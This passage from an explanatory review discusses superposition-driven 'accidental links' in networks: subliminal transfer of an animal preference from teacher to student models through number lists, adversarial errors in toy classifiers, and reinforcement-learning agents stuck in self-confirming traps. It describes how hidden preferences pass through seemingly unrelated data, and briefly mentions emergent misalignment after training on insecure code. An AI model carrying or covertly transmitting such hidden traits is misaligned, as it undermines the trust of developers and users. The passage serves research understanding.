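The preference can therefore pass between different models, but much more weakly. Small but statistically significant effects also appeared between Pythia and OLMo, two families with different designs. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) also show in *Learning Through Noise* that teacher and student do not need closely matched starting weights. Cloud's argument explains why shared starting weights help, but it cannot fully explain the transfer.

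The transfer between different models may not be accidental, because models trained on similar text could learn some of the same faint connections between animals and numbers. In the OLMo family, sharing only the training text gave a median gain of 3.4 points, compared with 2.1 for sharing only the starting weights. This fits the idea, though both figures cover only the students that beat every control.

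How the numbers carry the preference also varies. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared just as often, which removed any pattern in their order. The Pythia models still acquired 40–92% of the original preference, but the OLMo models acquired only 5–36%. In earlier experiments on larger models, Cloud's and Schrodi's groups found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

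Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It was strongest when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, and only when they set that restriction suitably. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights freely. Calling the effect an "artifact" now seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced it with unrestricted fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction before every example. After training, the model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when the questions came with that instruction. Without it, the model mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% before training. The two-overlap formula would predict this, because apart from the instruction, a question about animals has little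 in common with a list of numbers.

### Fragile classifiers

Crowding may also help to explain why tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make image classifiers give the wrong answer. Researchers tested this in toy classifiers that squeeze a list of independent features through a narrow layer, so neither meaning nor experience linked the features.

The more features had to share each dimension, the easier it was to make the classifier fail. An independent group repeated the experiments and found the same pattern, though some figures differed. In the replication, classifiers with one dimension per feature correctly classified 97–100% of the altered inputs, compared with only 19–30% for classifiers with four features per dimension.

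The original researchers also found signs of the same mechanism in real image classifiers, but nobody can control the overlaps there as precisely as in the toy model. The toy result is good evidence that accidental overlaps can cause errors, but not that they create lasting associations, because the weights do not change.

### Errors that an agent never corrects

Training normally removes harmful interference if the data expose it. In reinforcement learning, however, an agent's choices determine what data it gets. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can therefore get stuck with an overlap that makes a better option look worse.

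In their simplest example, an agent has to store three features in two dimensions. It first chooses action A or B, then has to report the values of two features. After A, it has to report either features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3. After B, it has to report either features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. B gives a bonus of 0.5, and the agent loses reward for every error.

An agent that always chooses A never has to report features 1 and 2 together. It does best by storing those two in the same direction, with feature 3 at right angles to them. It then makes no errors and earns 0.

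If this agent tries B, features 1 and 2 appear together half the time, and each distorts the reading of the other. The agent loses an average of 2 points when this happens, or 1 point per attempt. Even with the bonus, the agent averages −0.5 points from B, so it returns to A. If it had kept choosing B, it could have learned to store features 2 and 3 together instead, and would then have earned 0.5 points each time.

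The best arrangement stays exactly the same until B makes up about 38% of the agent's choices. An agent that starts by choosing B less than about 44% of the time will drift back to A, even if it finds the best arrangement for its data at every stage.

Shi and colleagues then trained neural networks on the task. When the networks had two dimensions, only 4 of 100 agents that started with a low preference for B ended up choosing it more than half the time, compared with all 100 that started with a high preference. When the networks had 64 dimensions, every agent ended up favouring B, whatever its initial preference. This suggests that the small number of dimensions, combined with the agent's early habits, caused the problem.

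A possible remedy is to give more weight to rare experiences. In the game Crafter, this raised the average score during training from 7.83 to 8.43 across three pairs of runs. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such gains "do not isolate superposition as their cause". Their proofs also assume particular reward losses and rules for updating the agent's choices. The researchers leave the search for harmful superposition in ordinary trained agents to future work.

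The example is also unusual because the agent loses reward only for errors on the features it has to report. A false reading of an absent feature doesn't reduce its reward, so the agent loses unusually little reward by storing two features in the same direction.

### How accidental links differ from related ones

The weaker transfer between different Pythia models suggests that accidental links depend heavily on a network's particular weights. In the toy classifiers, changes that fooled one network were more likely to fool another when the features tended to occur together, because the networks arranged those features in similar ways. Emergent misalignment has also appeared in models from several developers, as we would expect if it depends on relationships in the data.

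Accidental links are also hard to predict from the training data. Someone who read thousands of examples of insecure code might guess that a model trained on them would become less trustworthy, but nobody could guess from lists of numbers that a model trained on them would develop a preference for owls. Hadley and Gultepe argue that even closely related preferences, such as for lions and tigers, need not produce similar lists.

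Most of these effects also depended on unusual conditions that researchers had set up, just as the accidental overlaps in mice depended on researchers choosing which neurons to excite. In subliminal learning, the student model trains on thousands of outputs from a nearly identical model, and those outputs contain nothing about animals that could correct the new preference. Ordinary training data are more varied, so training on them is more likely to expose and remove an accidental link.

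A single side effect can involve both accidental links and links between related features. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of a teacher that favoured wolves often named the wolverine as their favourite animal, and students of a teacher that favoured dragonflies often chose bees. The link between numbers and dragonflies may well have been accidental, but dragonflies probably led to bees because the two are related.
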